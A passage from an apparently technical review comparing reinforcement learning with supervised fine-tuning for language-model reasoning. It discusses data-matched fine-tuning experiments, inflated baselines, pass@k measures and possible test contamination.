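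Comparisons between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning may also be unfair. Ren and colleagues point out that Huan and colleagues fine-tuned for a relatively short time. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that poor transfer after fine-tuning may reflect unfavourable training conditions rather than the method. Hou, Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026). Reinforcement learning uses several solutions per problem, eight in their case, while fine-tuning often uses one. They gave fine-tuning more data in stages.

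- With one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on mathematics but did worse on twelve general tests.
- With as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, it came close on the general tests.
- With as many solutions in total, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it drew level.
- With 10% of those solutions from a stronger model and 90% from the model already trained by reinforcement learning, it came out ahead.

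Fine-tuning can therefore transfer as well as reinforcement learning. However, most of the solutions in the best-performing mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so this approach does not yet remove the need for it. At the smallest data size, solutions from that model also transferred better than solutions from the stronger model. This is consistent with the idea that training does less harm when the text resembles what the model would already write.

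Weak starting scores affect this study too. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the general tests from 33.8% to 43.8%, but about 8 of those 10 points come from three tests with implausibly low baselines. On MMLU-Pro, one of the three, the score rose from 9.2%, about the level of guessing, to 45.7%. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scores 45.8% in G1's table without this reinforcement learning. On two tests with ordinary baselines, the gains were 3.5 and 0.1 points. This study and the one it re-examines both started from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so both partly measured which method taught the models to answer in a readable form.

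### New skills or old ones?

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides some of the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning brings out skills a model already has. Training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics problems with checked answers, and the chat requests are very unlikely to have taught the mathematics. In ScaleLogic, however, the choice of training problems made a large difference, and random rewards produced no improvement. The two findings are compatible if the base model can already reason carefully some of the time and training helps to the extent that it rewards careful reasoning.

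One check is to count the problems a model solves at least once in several attempts. After training on the richest ScaleLogic problems, the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 40.0% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, but fell from 76.3% to 72.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The increase doesn't prove that the model learned something new, because training may only have made it more likely to solve problems it could already solve occasionally. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and raising the chance per attempt to 30% increases this to 94%. Hundreds of attempts per problem would better show what the original model could do.

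Models may also have seen the test questions, or similar ones, in pretraining, and reinforcement learning could then help them recall the answers. The ScaleLogic model gained 22 points on AIME 2024 and 11 on AIME 2025. A larger gain on the older test would be expected if its problems were more familiar, but with only 30 problems in each test, the difference could be chance. Kabra and colleagues' results are harder to explain by recall. One of their five tests uses passages and questions rewritten so that remembered facts no longer help, and training on invented worlds improved the models on that test too. Memory for facts therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the models could still have learned to follow links during pretraining.
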